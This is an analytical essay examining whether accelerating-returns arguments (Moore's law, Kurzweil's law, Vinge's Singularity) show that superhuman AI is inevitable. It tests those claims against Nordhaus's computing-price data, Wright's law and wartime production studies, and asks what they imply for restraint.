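# Technological determinism in accelerating-returns arguments and its effect on AI strategy

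## The argument and the terms it uses

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, with little room for choice. In the 1990s a small number of computer scientists, science fiction writers and futurists applied a version of it to artificial intelligence. Computers had grown exponentially more powerful for decades, and they concluded that machines cleverer than people would arrive within a few more decades, whatever governments did. Some of their readers based practical advice on this conclusion, and AI companies and politicians still use parts of the reasoning when they explain their plans.

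### Moore's law, accelerating returns and the Singularity

In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he lengthened the period to about two years, and that version became known as Moore's law. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by 32 in a decade, about 1,000 in twenty years and about a million in forty. On a chart whose vertical axis rises by a factor of ten at each mark, this growth appears as a straight line, which is very tempting to extend.

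Moore's law describes only what one industry did, whereas Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and forecaster, applied his law of accelerating returns to technology in general. Kurzweil's law holds that each generation of tools helps people make the next, so technological progress grows exponentially across successive technologies. When one technology nears its physical limits, another takes over, so on this account the trend would continue after the silicon chip. Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a curve of computing power that keeps rising through wars and depressions.

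In these arguments, the "Singularity" means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence together with the break in history expected to follow. The word in this sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as the idea's first appearance in print. Vinge gave a fuller statement at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created, probably between 2005 and 2030, and based those dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Vinge expected such an intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent successors, on ever shorter timescales. The statistician I. J. Good had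 described this runaway process in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought people's existing models of the world would stop working beyond that point. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* likens this to the way modern physics loses its power to predict at a singularity in space-time.

To predict machine intelligence from hardware trends, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the best-known one. According to Vinge, most participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw computing power.

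Many of the people who took these forecasts seriously met on the Extropian mailing list, a 1990s email forum for people who hoped technology would overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young, self-taught writer on the list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original plan was to build a benevolent superhuman AI before anyone built a dangerous one.

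### What "determinism" can mean

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines the strong form of technological determinism as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. Few scholars defend this view. Tudge and Schmitt write in *Acting Upon Us* (2026) that science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society affect each other, has conclusively rejected it. But the term also covers weaker claims, some of them quite plausible, and the accelerating-returns argument about AI draws on more than one.

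In his essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner took up Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you feudal society and the steam-mill industrial capitalism. He split it into two questions, whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a given pattern on society.

Heilbroner answered yes to the first question, with some nervousness. His evidence was that inventors in different places often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that scientists can say in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example, or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He gave two deeper reasons for the order, which were that an age is limited by what it knows and by what its workshops can make. James Watt and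 Matthew Boulton knew how a steam engine should work but struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder. A new machine becomes a working technology only after a whole set of industries reaches a certain level, which requires a slow accumulation of capital.

Heilbroner's second answer was more guarded. Steam-powered factories need workers who keep the machine's hours and managers to supervise them. But the technology does not determine who owns the factory, since the Soviet Union and the United States ran similar plants under opposite political systems. Heilbroner could tell that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but not whether it would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar".

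Heilbroner's sequence gives AI forecasters much less than they need, because it applies only to societies that want to develop the technology and gives the order of events but not their timing. It also leaves room for societies to steer technology. Manufacture with interchangeable parts failed to take hold in France and England, where it attracted little interest from government or the market, and succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. The essay ends by treating determinism as a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science have unleashed technical change while the means of controlling it remain rudimentary. If that is right, how far technology develops by itself depends partly on institutions that people can build.

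The political scientist Bruce Bimber later distinguished three meanings that writers give to "determinism". His essay appeared alongside a reprint of Heilbroner's in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (MIT Press, 1994).

- *Nomological* determinism (from the Greek for "law") is the claim that technology develops and changes society by something like a law of nature, whatever people happen to want.
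- *Normative* determinism is the claim that a society has come to prize efficiency and productivity so highly that it no longer weighs them against anything else. Technology then seems to run by itself, but only because people have stopped asking whether they want it.
- The *unintended-consequences* account points out that technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or chose, so that even careful people do not fully control the result.

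Bimber thought that only the nomological account should be called determinism. The other two describe habits of mind and failures of foresight. According to The Frailest Thing's review of the collection, *Does Technology Drive History?*, Bimber also concluded that a theory of history strict enough to meet the nomological standard would be implausible, and that the debate would go better without the word "determinism".

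Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wanted to keep the term "technological determinism". Dafoe wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject and published a typology of determinist claims in 2015. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Dafoe recalled academic colleagues saying that determinism was a straw man. In close studies of particular inventions, they had found people with competing visions making choices, and no sign that the bicycle had to look the way it does. Dafoe accepts those findings but thinks the method misses large patterns, such as the regularity of Moore's law. Dafoe counts the newer "scaling laws" among these patterns. They are measured regularities that relate an AI model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

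Dafoe's typology includes "technological politics", in which people build their political aims into a design, as with Parisian boulevards made wide and straight enough for cavalry. It also includes "technological momentum", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the inertia that a large system gains as people invest money in it and arrange their lives around it. Hughes thought people could shape a system fairly freely when it was young, but only with difficulty once it was old. Most important for AI, Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition explains the large patterns. Any group may ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the rest come under pressure to adopt it too or lose their resources to the adopter. Over time, technologies that help their users compete will spread, even if most people would have preferred to do without them.

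Because this kind of determinism works through human decisions rather than a law of nature, it is easier to believe than Bimber's nomological kind, but it is also conditional. The competitive pressure exists only where there are rivals, the technology gives a real advantage, and the rivals cannot agree to hold back.

The timescale of the claim also matters. It may be nearly certain that some society will eventually build a technology that is possible and very useful. A twenty-year delay would barely show on a chart of the history of civilisation, but it could be most of what is at stake for anyone deciding what to do about AI.

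Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is close to the nomological sense of determinism, since it treats the growth of computing as a regularity that holds across inventors, companies and countries. Vinge thought the Singularity unavoidable because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only let somebody else gain it. Dafoe described the same mechanism two decades later. The Singularity Institute's plan to build first relies on the same premise about rivals. The normative sense fits people who treat greater capability as reason enough to build. The unintended-consequences sense applies to a different worry, about what happens once the machine exists. Vinge imagined researchers setting off the decisive event by accident, while adjusting the parameters of a model that had never worked before.

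### The six steps

Pieced together from these writers, the argument goes like this:

1. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, through every disruption.
2. So it will go on growing.
3. Enough computing power makes superhuman AI feasible, by a date that one can estimate from the curve.
4. No person, company or government can stop this, because others would go on.
5. So restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing, pausing, limiting or banning of the technology, is futile or harmful.
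6. So the best course is to build a benevolent AI first, and soon.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to a forecast, consisting of a record, an extrapolation from it, and a date. Measurements can support or undermine them. Vinge treated them as testable and described how they could fail if hardware curves levelled off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. The date is especially uncertain because it depends on estimates of the brain's computing power. A minority at the 1992 workshop thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years and the second in about 66. Two people who agree about Moore's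 law could therefore disagree by almost half a century about step 3. These estimates also leave out the time needed to develop software, which Vinge expected to involve many false starts.

Step 4 is the inevitability claim, that a technology will be built whatever anyone decides. The reason given for it is the "someone else will" argument, that stopping is pointless because a rival would build the same thing, perhaps less carefully. This is a claim about human choice, so the relevant evidence is how people behave when they have reason to stop: whether they keep agreements, whether they can detect cheating, and how much they lose by waiting. Data on chips bear on this only indirectly. They show that the incentives to build were strong, but hardly anyone was trying to halt the growth of computing during the period the curve covers, so the curve is poor evidence of what a serious attempt would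 achieve. A technology could also be impossible to stop even if its progress were slow and erratic.

Step 1 is the claim that progress has been fast, steps 2 and 3 that it is predictable, and only step 4 that nobody can prevent it. Readers can easily move from the first claim to the last without noticing the difference, because the same chart seems to illustrate all three.

Step 4 also differs from an ordinary forecast because believing it can help make it true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses who presented AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". As the study interprets him, Senator Richard Blumenthal started from the same premise and concluded that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. This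 is the move from step 4 to step 5, and Blumenthal's vote would help decide whether a pause happened.

Steps 5 and 6 give advice, so they need premises about what is worth having as well as about what will happen. Even if nobody can prevent superhuman AI forever, restraint is futile only if delay is worth nothing, and a delay might allow time for safety research or an agreement between governments. The claim that restraint does harm needs a further premise, for instance that careful developers would obey a ban and careless ones would ignore it. Step 6 also assumes that somebody knows how to make an AI benevolent, that a well-meaning group can build superhuman AI first, and that its efforts would not simply speed up everyone else. The word "soon" is based on the date in step 3, so it is no more certain than that date.

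Vinge accepted something close to the first four steps but did not arrive at the sixth. "We are the initiators", Vinge wrote, meaning that people could still influence the conditions under which the Singularity began. But most of the essay's practical suggestions were for "intelligence amplification", the improvement of human abilities through better interfaces, networks and teams of people and computers, such as mixed teams at chess tournaments. Vinge did not want less AI research, but thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. If so, the rivalry that defeats a ban in step 4 is also a serious problem for the careful builder in step 6, who would have to win the race with a less able machine.

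## Computing growth through wars and depressions as evidence of inevitability

Kurzweil bases his claim that nobody can stop the growth of computing largely on the fact that nothing has stopped it so far. His chart of computing power per dollar starts with the tabulating machines used in the 1890 US census and runs through two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War, and he sees no effect from any of them. If events that large made no difference, a law or treaty may seem unlikely to make one.

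### From the chart to the claim

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil argued that another technology would take over when the silicon chip reached its limits, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He set out the data more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic axis. By his reckoning, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He calls this "double" exponential growth, because the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

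The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last, so Kurzweil thinks the trend must have a deeper cause than the chip industry's plans. In the 2009 interview he called the trend an "inexorable progression".

Other people drew the same conclusion from the chart. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, told a Stanford audience in 2009 that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". The summary printed with Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009) goes further, saying technology evolves at a "steady and unstoppable pace". Jurvetson was describing how past events affected the curve, but "unstoppable" is a claim about what anyone could do to it, and the chart has no data on that.

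Kurzweil cites economic competition as a reason nobody could stop the trend. He expects machine intelligence to arrive through millions of small advances, each of which pays for itself. At his own speech-recognition company, the previous version of the software sold for perhaps a quarter of the latest one's price, and the company could not give away versions two generations old. A rival whose software fell behind went out of business. To halt this, Kurzweil wrote in 2001, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". This motive is close to the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes, but it shows only that stopping would be costly, so Kurzweil relies on the growth curve to show that nobody could stop the growth.

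In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil updates the chart and reports that computing per dollar now doubles about every sixteen months, and that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. The new chart runs from 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil starts it in 1939 so that he can compare programmable computers with one another, and notes that rougher figures take the trend back to the 1880s. This is a sensible choice, but it leaves out the First World War and nearly all of the Depression, so readers cannot use the new chart to check his claims about them.

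### The feedback model

Kurzweil also gives a mathematical account of why the growth should continue. It appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The simplest version has two quantities. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions:

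V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. In the second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate.

Growth at a fixed rate of interest has a constant doubling time, but in Kurzweil's data the doubling times get shorter. He therefore adds a third quantity, N, for the resources people devote to computing, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, with N = c₃e^(c₄t). The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₁c₂N, which itself rises exponentially, so the result is a double exponential.

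Kurzweil writes that one can model recessions, including the Great Depression, as a "fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, and that the economy then "snaps back" to where it would have been without them.

Kurzweil assumes that N, the resources in his model, will grow, and does not derive this from anything else in the model. If N halves, the growth rate halves. If N stays constant, growth goes back to an ordinary exponential, and if N falls to zero, growth stops. Someone who thinks restraint is futile therefore needs a reason from outside the equations why no government or agreement could reduce N.

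Kurzweil's models also do not make computing snap back to its old path after an interruption. In the simple model, a five-year halt delays all later growth by five years, because knowledge resumes growing from the level at which it stopped. In the fuller model, if the available resources have kept rising during the halt, growth resumes at a faster rate and the lag in years shrinks, but the level stays below the old path. Kurzweil's remark about snapping back is about the economy, and he has not built that effect into his account of computing.

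Kurzweil also chose the form of the equations partly to fit the record. The appendix shows that a slightly different assumption, dW/dt = W², would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. He rejects it because matter and energy seem finite and because the trends so far look like a double exponential. That is a reasonable way to choose between equations, but the chosen equations' fit to the chart is then not separate evidence that the trend will last.

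### How smooth the record is

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus built a longer series with more machines. He collected prices and performance for 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006, and expressed each machine's speed as a multiple of a person's speed calculating by hand. He measured early machines mostly on addition and later ones on standard sets of tasks, such as compressing files and playing chess, then linked the different measures together. His costs include running a machine as well as buying it.

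Nordhaus agrees with Kurzweil about the size of the growth. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and he knew of no other good or service whose productivity had grown nearly as fast. But he found a sharp break in the trend. His statistical test placed it in 1944, though the test could not clearly distinguish that year from those around it. His regression gives the following rates for the fall in the price of computing power after inflation, compounded continuously. The halving times are calculated from these rates.

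| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The figure for the years before 1945 is not statistically different from zero. Nordhaus's second method, which compares typical machines from each period, gives gains of around 3 per cent a year before the war, about the same as in the economy as a whole. By either method, calculating machines were then an ordinary technology. Nordhaus also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion won four of five events against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

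This seriously weakens the claim about the Depression. Computing was still improving slowly at the time, so there was no fast trend for the slump to interrupt.

The two accounts of the pre-war years also differ widely. Kurzweil's doubling every three years would mean a thousandfold gain between 1910 and 1940. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, also estimates a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus puts the progress from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten. Different definitions must account for some of this gap, and Nordhaus warns that his pre-1945 figures may contain large errors. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 and thought the data reasonably reliable for only 12. When careful people disagree a hundredfold about the total growth, the data cannot show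 that one bad decade had no effect on it.

The record after 1945 is much better and shows fast, nearly continuous growth, but this period includes no world war or great depression. Nordhaus remarks that growth in the last three decades of his study took place in a fairly stable industry, in what he calls the world's most stable country. Kurzweil's newer chart adds the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic, which is useful evidence that the trend can continue through a severe recession.

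### What a five-year halt would look like

Suppose that computing per dollar doubles every two years, then stops growing for five. It misses 2.5 doublings, so when growth resumes, a dollar buys about 5.7 (2^2.5) times less computing than it would have without the halt. On a logarithmic axis, this gap is 0.75 of an order of magnitude. A century of doubling every two years covers about 15 orders of magnitude, so on a chart 15 centimetres tall, the line would run three-quarters of a centimetre lower after the halt.

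At Kurzweil's own rate for 1910 to 1950, stopping all work on calculating machines for half of the 1930s would have lowered performance by a factor of 3.2. A drop of that size would be visible if the data points lay exactly on a line, but they scatter. According to Nordhaus, estimates of how well the early machines performed differ by as much as a factor of three, which is about as large as the effect of the five-year stop.

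Kurzweil's choice of points makes an interruption even harder to see. He plots 49 famous machines, an average of about one every two years. Fewer notable machines appear in a bad period, so the chart has a gap there instead of a dip, and readers mentally connect the points on either side.

A real slowdown may already have gone unnoticed in this way. If prices had kept falling from 1975 to 1985 as quickly as in the previous decade, computing in 1985 would have cost less than a quarter of what it did. A four-year halt in the earlier decline would have had the same effect. This estimate is shaky because the change falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, Nordhaus's other method places the slowdown somewhat earlier, and he could not explain it. The very fast decade that followed also more than made up for the slowdown. Still, Kurzweil describes growth as speeding up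 through these years.

Recent growth is faster and recent data are better, so a halt today would be easier to spot. With computing doubling every sixteen months, a five-year halt would leave it a factor of about 13 below the trend. But the argument from wars and depressions depends on the older part of the chart, where a five-year delay could easily go unnoticed. A government might hope to gain about five years from a policy of delay, so someone could accept everything the chart shows about the long run and still think such a policy worth trying.

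### Wars and depressions as tests

None of the events on Kurzweil's list was an attempt to stop computing. Firms have less to spend in a depression, but they can still build and buy calculators, and a firm short of money may want cheaper bookkeeping even more. Growth through these events therefore does not show that computing would keep growing under deliberate restrictions, just as a town's growth through several recessions would not show that it would keep growing after the council stopped issuing building permits.

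The Second World War is an even weaker test, because governments at war wanted computers and paid for them. Britain built codebreaking machines to read German ciphers, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. In the caption to his own version of the chart, Moravec says the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the war. The data also reflect the military's role. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the list of sources for the chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, includes a history of electronic computers in the US Army's Ordnance Corps, and Nordhaus took most of his figures for 1945 to 1961 from Army technical manuals. Kurzweil picks one machine to represent each of his five technologies, and at least three of these did government work: the census tabulators, the wartime codebreaking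 machine and the transistor computers of the early space launches.

The war did not necessarily cause all of Nordhaus's break. He did not examine who paid for the machines, and engineers already had relays and vacuum tubes, so electronic computers would probably have come within some years anyway. But the largest change of pace in the record came when states urgently wanted more computing. That suggests that government action affects the pace of growth, and it gives no support to the idea that governments are powerless over it.

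Kurzweil has another explanation of why events affect the curve so little. In a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, he compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole follows precise laws, and he argues that technology's overall trend is likewise predictable even though single projects are not. This explains well why one company's failure does not change the curve, since good and bad luck average out over thousands of projects. It does not cover a change that pushes all the projects in the same direction. The pressure of a gas is predictable only if one knows its temperature and volume, and people can change those. The Depression did push most firms the same way, which makes it the best of Kurzweil's examples, but the data for those years are the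 worst.

The chart also measures the price of computing, not the building of AI. If every government had banned AI research in 1980 while people went on buying computers for payrolls, games and weather forecasts, the line might look much as it does now. Kurzweil's own essay allows for this sort of distinction. He thought giving up all nanotechnology was out of the question but supported a promise not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

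### Technologies that stalled

Computing's uninterrupted growth is weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems if computing was picked from the history of technology because it grew along a smooth exponential. A technology whose growth had been interrupted would not have been picked. The *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* makes this objection and says that many technologies have broken the law of accelerating returns without Kurzweil mentioning them.

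The speed of passenger aircraft, for example, stalled even though capitalism survived and manufacturers and airlines competed hard. Cruising speed rose from roughly 100 miles an hour in the 1920s to more than 500 with the jets of the late 1950s. Extending that curve would have predicted routine flights at several thousand miles an hour before the end of the century. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but it left service in 2003, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of 1960. Extra speed was not worth it because of fuel, noise and ticket prices.

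Kurzweil later narrowed his claim. In 2001 he wrote that the law of accelerating returns applies to all of technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2017 conversation *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he claimed it for every information technology but not for every technology. The narrower law is easier to defend, although some measures have stalled in computing too. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), examines several of them. It reports that processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and fell well short of the projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Chip makers kept adding transistors by putting several processors on one chip. MIRI notes that Kurzweil knows about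 the stall and tends to emphasise performance per dollar. MIRI considers this perfectly reasonable, and it is, since buyers care about what they get for their money. But if the law is always judged by a measure that is still rising, no stalled measure can count as evidence against it.

Kurzweil faced a related charge about a different chart, which shows milestones in evolution and human history arriving faster and faster. Critics suspected him of choosing events that fit the trend. Kurzweil (2007) replied that he had plotted fourteen lists by other people, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and that the acceleration was still there. This clears him of picking convenient points, but the lists may share a bias, because most people remember recent events in finer detail than remote ones.

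His stronger defence is that he made a forecast in advance. In 2017 he said that he had discovered the trend in 1981 and projected it to 2050, and that 36 years later it was "exactly where it should be". A forecast that comes true is much better evidence than a curve fitted to the past, and it answers much of the selection objection. But a successful forecast supports the claim that computing growth is predictable, not that nobody could have prevented it.

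### A succession of technologies

Kurzweil's best reply to his critics is that the trend spans a series of technologies. Each one follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. He agrees that exponential growth in any one technology must end, as it did for Australia's rabbits once they had eaten the foliage. In computing, though, a new technology has taken over each time. Engineers in the 1950s made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could shrink them no further and still keep the vacuum. Computing then moved on to transistors, which work in a different way. In 2007 Kurzweil described the mechanism as "research pressure", meaning that as one technology approaches its limit, people look harder for the next.

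Computing's long record of growth is a strong answer to anyone who expects physics to end that growth soon. Kurzweil noted in 2007 that some people had predicted the end of Moore's law for as early as 2002. He had expected it by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow. The most advanced AI chips in 2026 still use silicon transistors, so he was wrong about when a successor would arrive, but he was right that computing per dollar would keep growing. After so many failed predictions of a halt, it would be unwise to plan on hardware progress stalling on its own.

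The succession of five computing technologies is limited evidence for a law because it includes only four transitions. The earliest happened either in the period when Nordhaus finds little growth or close to the break in the 1940s. The gains in the last three decades of his study came from improving one basic design, the stored-program computer on a microprocessor, so the best data include no transitions.

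The reply supports both sides of the debate over restraint. If governments restricted one kind of chip, research pressure would favour another kind, which might come from a laboratory outside their rules. This is probably the best argument for inevitability that the chart can support. But governments could instead limit the amount of computing that a developer may use to train an AI system, and that limit would apply equally to silicon, nanotubes or anything else. Research pressure also comes from people who want more computing and pay others to find ways of providing it. When a technology reaches a physical limit, those people still want more and have a reason to spend more on research. If they wanted less, or could no longer pay, the pressure would fall, and the next technology would come later or might not come at all.

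## How money, demand and expectation keep the curve going

Kurzweil's chart plots computing power against the calendar, which makes the passing of time look like the cause of progress. Economists who study falling costs have often plotted them against the total number of units made so far. For most technologies the two methods fit the past about equally well, but they give different predictions for what would happen if people bought less.

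### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls in a regular way as a factory builds more of them. Wright's law is usually written

y = B·x^(−w)

where y is the cost of one unit, x is the total number made so far, B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20 per cent cheaper, which is about what Wright observed. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing, though x also stands in for anything else that grows with output, such as research spending.

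Moore's law, in the general form that economists test, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Now suppose that total production itself grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

y = B·(e^(gt))^(−w) = B·e^(−wgt)

Time is now the only variable in the formula, but cost still depends on production because costs fall at the rate wg, where g is the growth rate of production. If g halves, costs fall half as fast.

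Suppose a component costs $100 today and gets 20 per cent cheaper each time total production doubles, which has so far happened every two years. Its price has therefore been falling by 10.6 per cent a year. Moore's law predicts a price of $33 in ten years and $11 in twenty, whatever happens to production. Under Wright's law, the price depends on how much is produced, and so on what buyers and manufacturers do.

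| What happens to production from now on | Price in 10 years | Price in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The total keeps doubling every two years | $33 | $11 |
| The total doubles every four years | $57 | $33 |
| Factories keep making the same number each year | $62 | $51 |
| Production stops | $100 | $100 |

In the third case the factories produce the same amount each year, so each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. Someone with only the past prices could not tell which law applied, because both fit them perfectly.

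### Tests on other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy. They had 10 to 39 years of data for each technology. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and measured the errors, then repeated this for other years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

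The two laws did almost equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979 that exponential growth in production would make the two laws indistinguishable. If Sahal was right, dividing the rate at which a technology's cost fell by the rate at which its production grew should give w, and the result in the data was very close to w.

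Nagy and colleagues describe Moore's law as the hypothesis that progress is "inexorable", meaning that it depends on time and not on things people control, such as research. Kurzweil used the same word for his trend. Testing that hypothesis against Wright's requires technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, but Nagy and colleagues had too few in their database. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods.

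They also found that exponential improvement is common. Beer production, for example, follows Moore's law at a slower rate. Few people would call brewing unstoppable, so an exponential curve does not by itself show that a technology is beyond control.

These studies support the claim that progress is predictable, within limits. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which costs fall at a steady average rate but each year adds a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They used the model to calculate how large forecast errors were likely to be, and the results matched the errors that past forecasts would have had. The errors can be large. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020,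 with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Settling the matter requires an episode in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, rather than more data of this kind.

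### American war production

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. In peacetime, people buy more when prices fall, so a link between output and cost does not show which caused the other. During the war, the armed forces ordered mainly what the fighting required. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then dropped, so it did not simply increase with time.

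Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached about 400 vehicles a month by September and cut output sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling even as monthly output dropped, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost came from a time trend that was independent of experience with the product. The trend accounted for 33 per cent of the fall in 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60 per cent in the unit costs of more than 500 military products, and 54 per cent in price indices for government contracts. They attributed the rest to experience and concluded that the two mattered about equally.

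The firmest result comes from the labour data, where each doubling of experience cut the labour needed by about 14 per cent after allowing for the time trend. Unit costs fell by only about 4 per cent per doubling, and in the contract data the effect of experience vanished when the researchers let each category have its own time trend. Results also varied widely between products. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in bulk, whereas the chip industry keeps replacing its products, so the split between experience and the time trend could be quite different for chips.

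Still, the study is the best evidence here that demand can cause costs to fall. It also gives some support to the view that progress would continue without any particular buyer, since a third or more of the improvement did not depend on experience with the product. But this "exogenous" part is only outside the control of one product's makers. It includes, for example, ideas from other industries, which somebody also pays for. A company that stopped making chips could still benefit from progress elsewhere, but there would be less of that progress if the whole industry cut back.

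### The rising cost of each doubling

Moore's law also depends on a growing amount of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment by the wages of highly educated workers, to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

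Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The factor depends on whose spending one counts. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives 8, while counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives 352. The figure of 352 is misleadingly high, because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Research effort rose steeply on every measure.

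This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's feedback model, in which the growth rate is proportional to N, the resources people devote to computing. An 18-fold rise in N should have made growth 18 times faster, but for chip density it only kept growth from slowing.

At 2014's research productivity, an effort the size of 1971's would have increased chip density by about 2 per cent a year, doubling it every 36 years. This exaggerates the slowdown that would have occurred if the industry had never expanded its research, because it would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. But it gives a sense of how much the straight line on the chart depends on rising research budgets. Factories have also become more expensive, with the cost of a chip plant doubling about every four years and reaching about $14 billion by 2015.

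The industry found the money every time for more than forty years, as a believer in inevitability could point out. This shows how strong the incentive was. Companies could afford the research because people kept finding uses for cheaper chips and buying more of them.

### A target that firms share

Companies must commit to research and factories years before they sell the resulting chips, so they need some idea of how fast the technology will improve. In the 1996 essay collection *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a pattern of technical change persists partly because engineers and others believe that it will.

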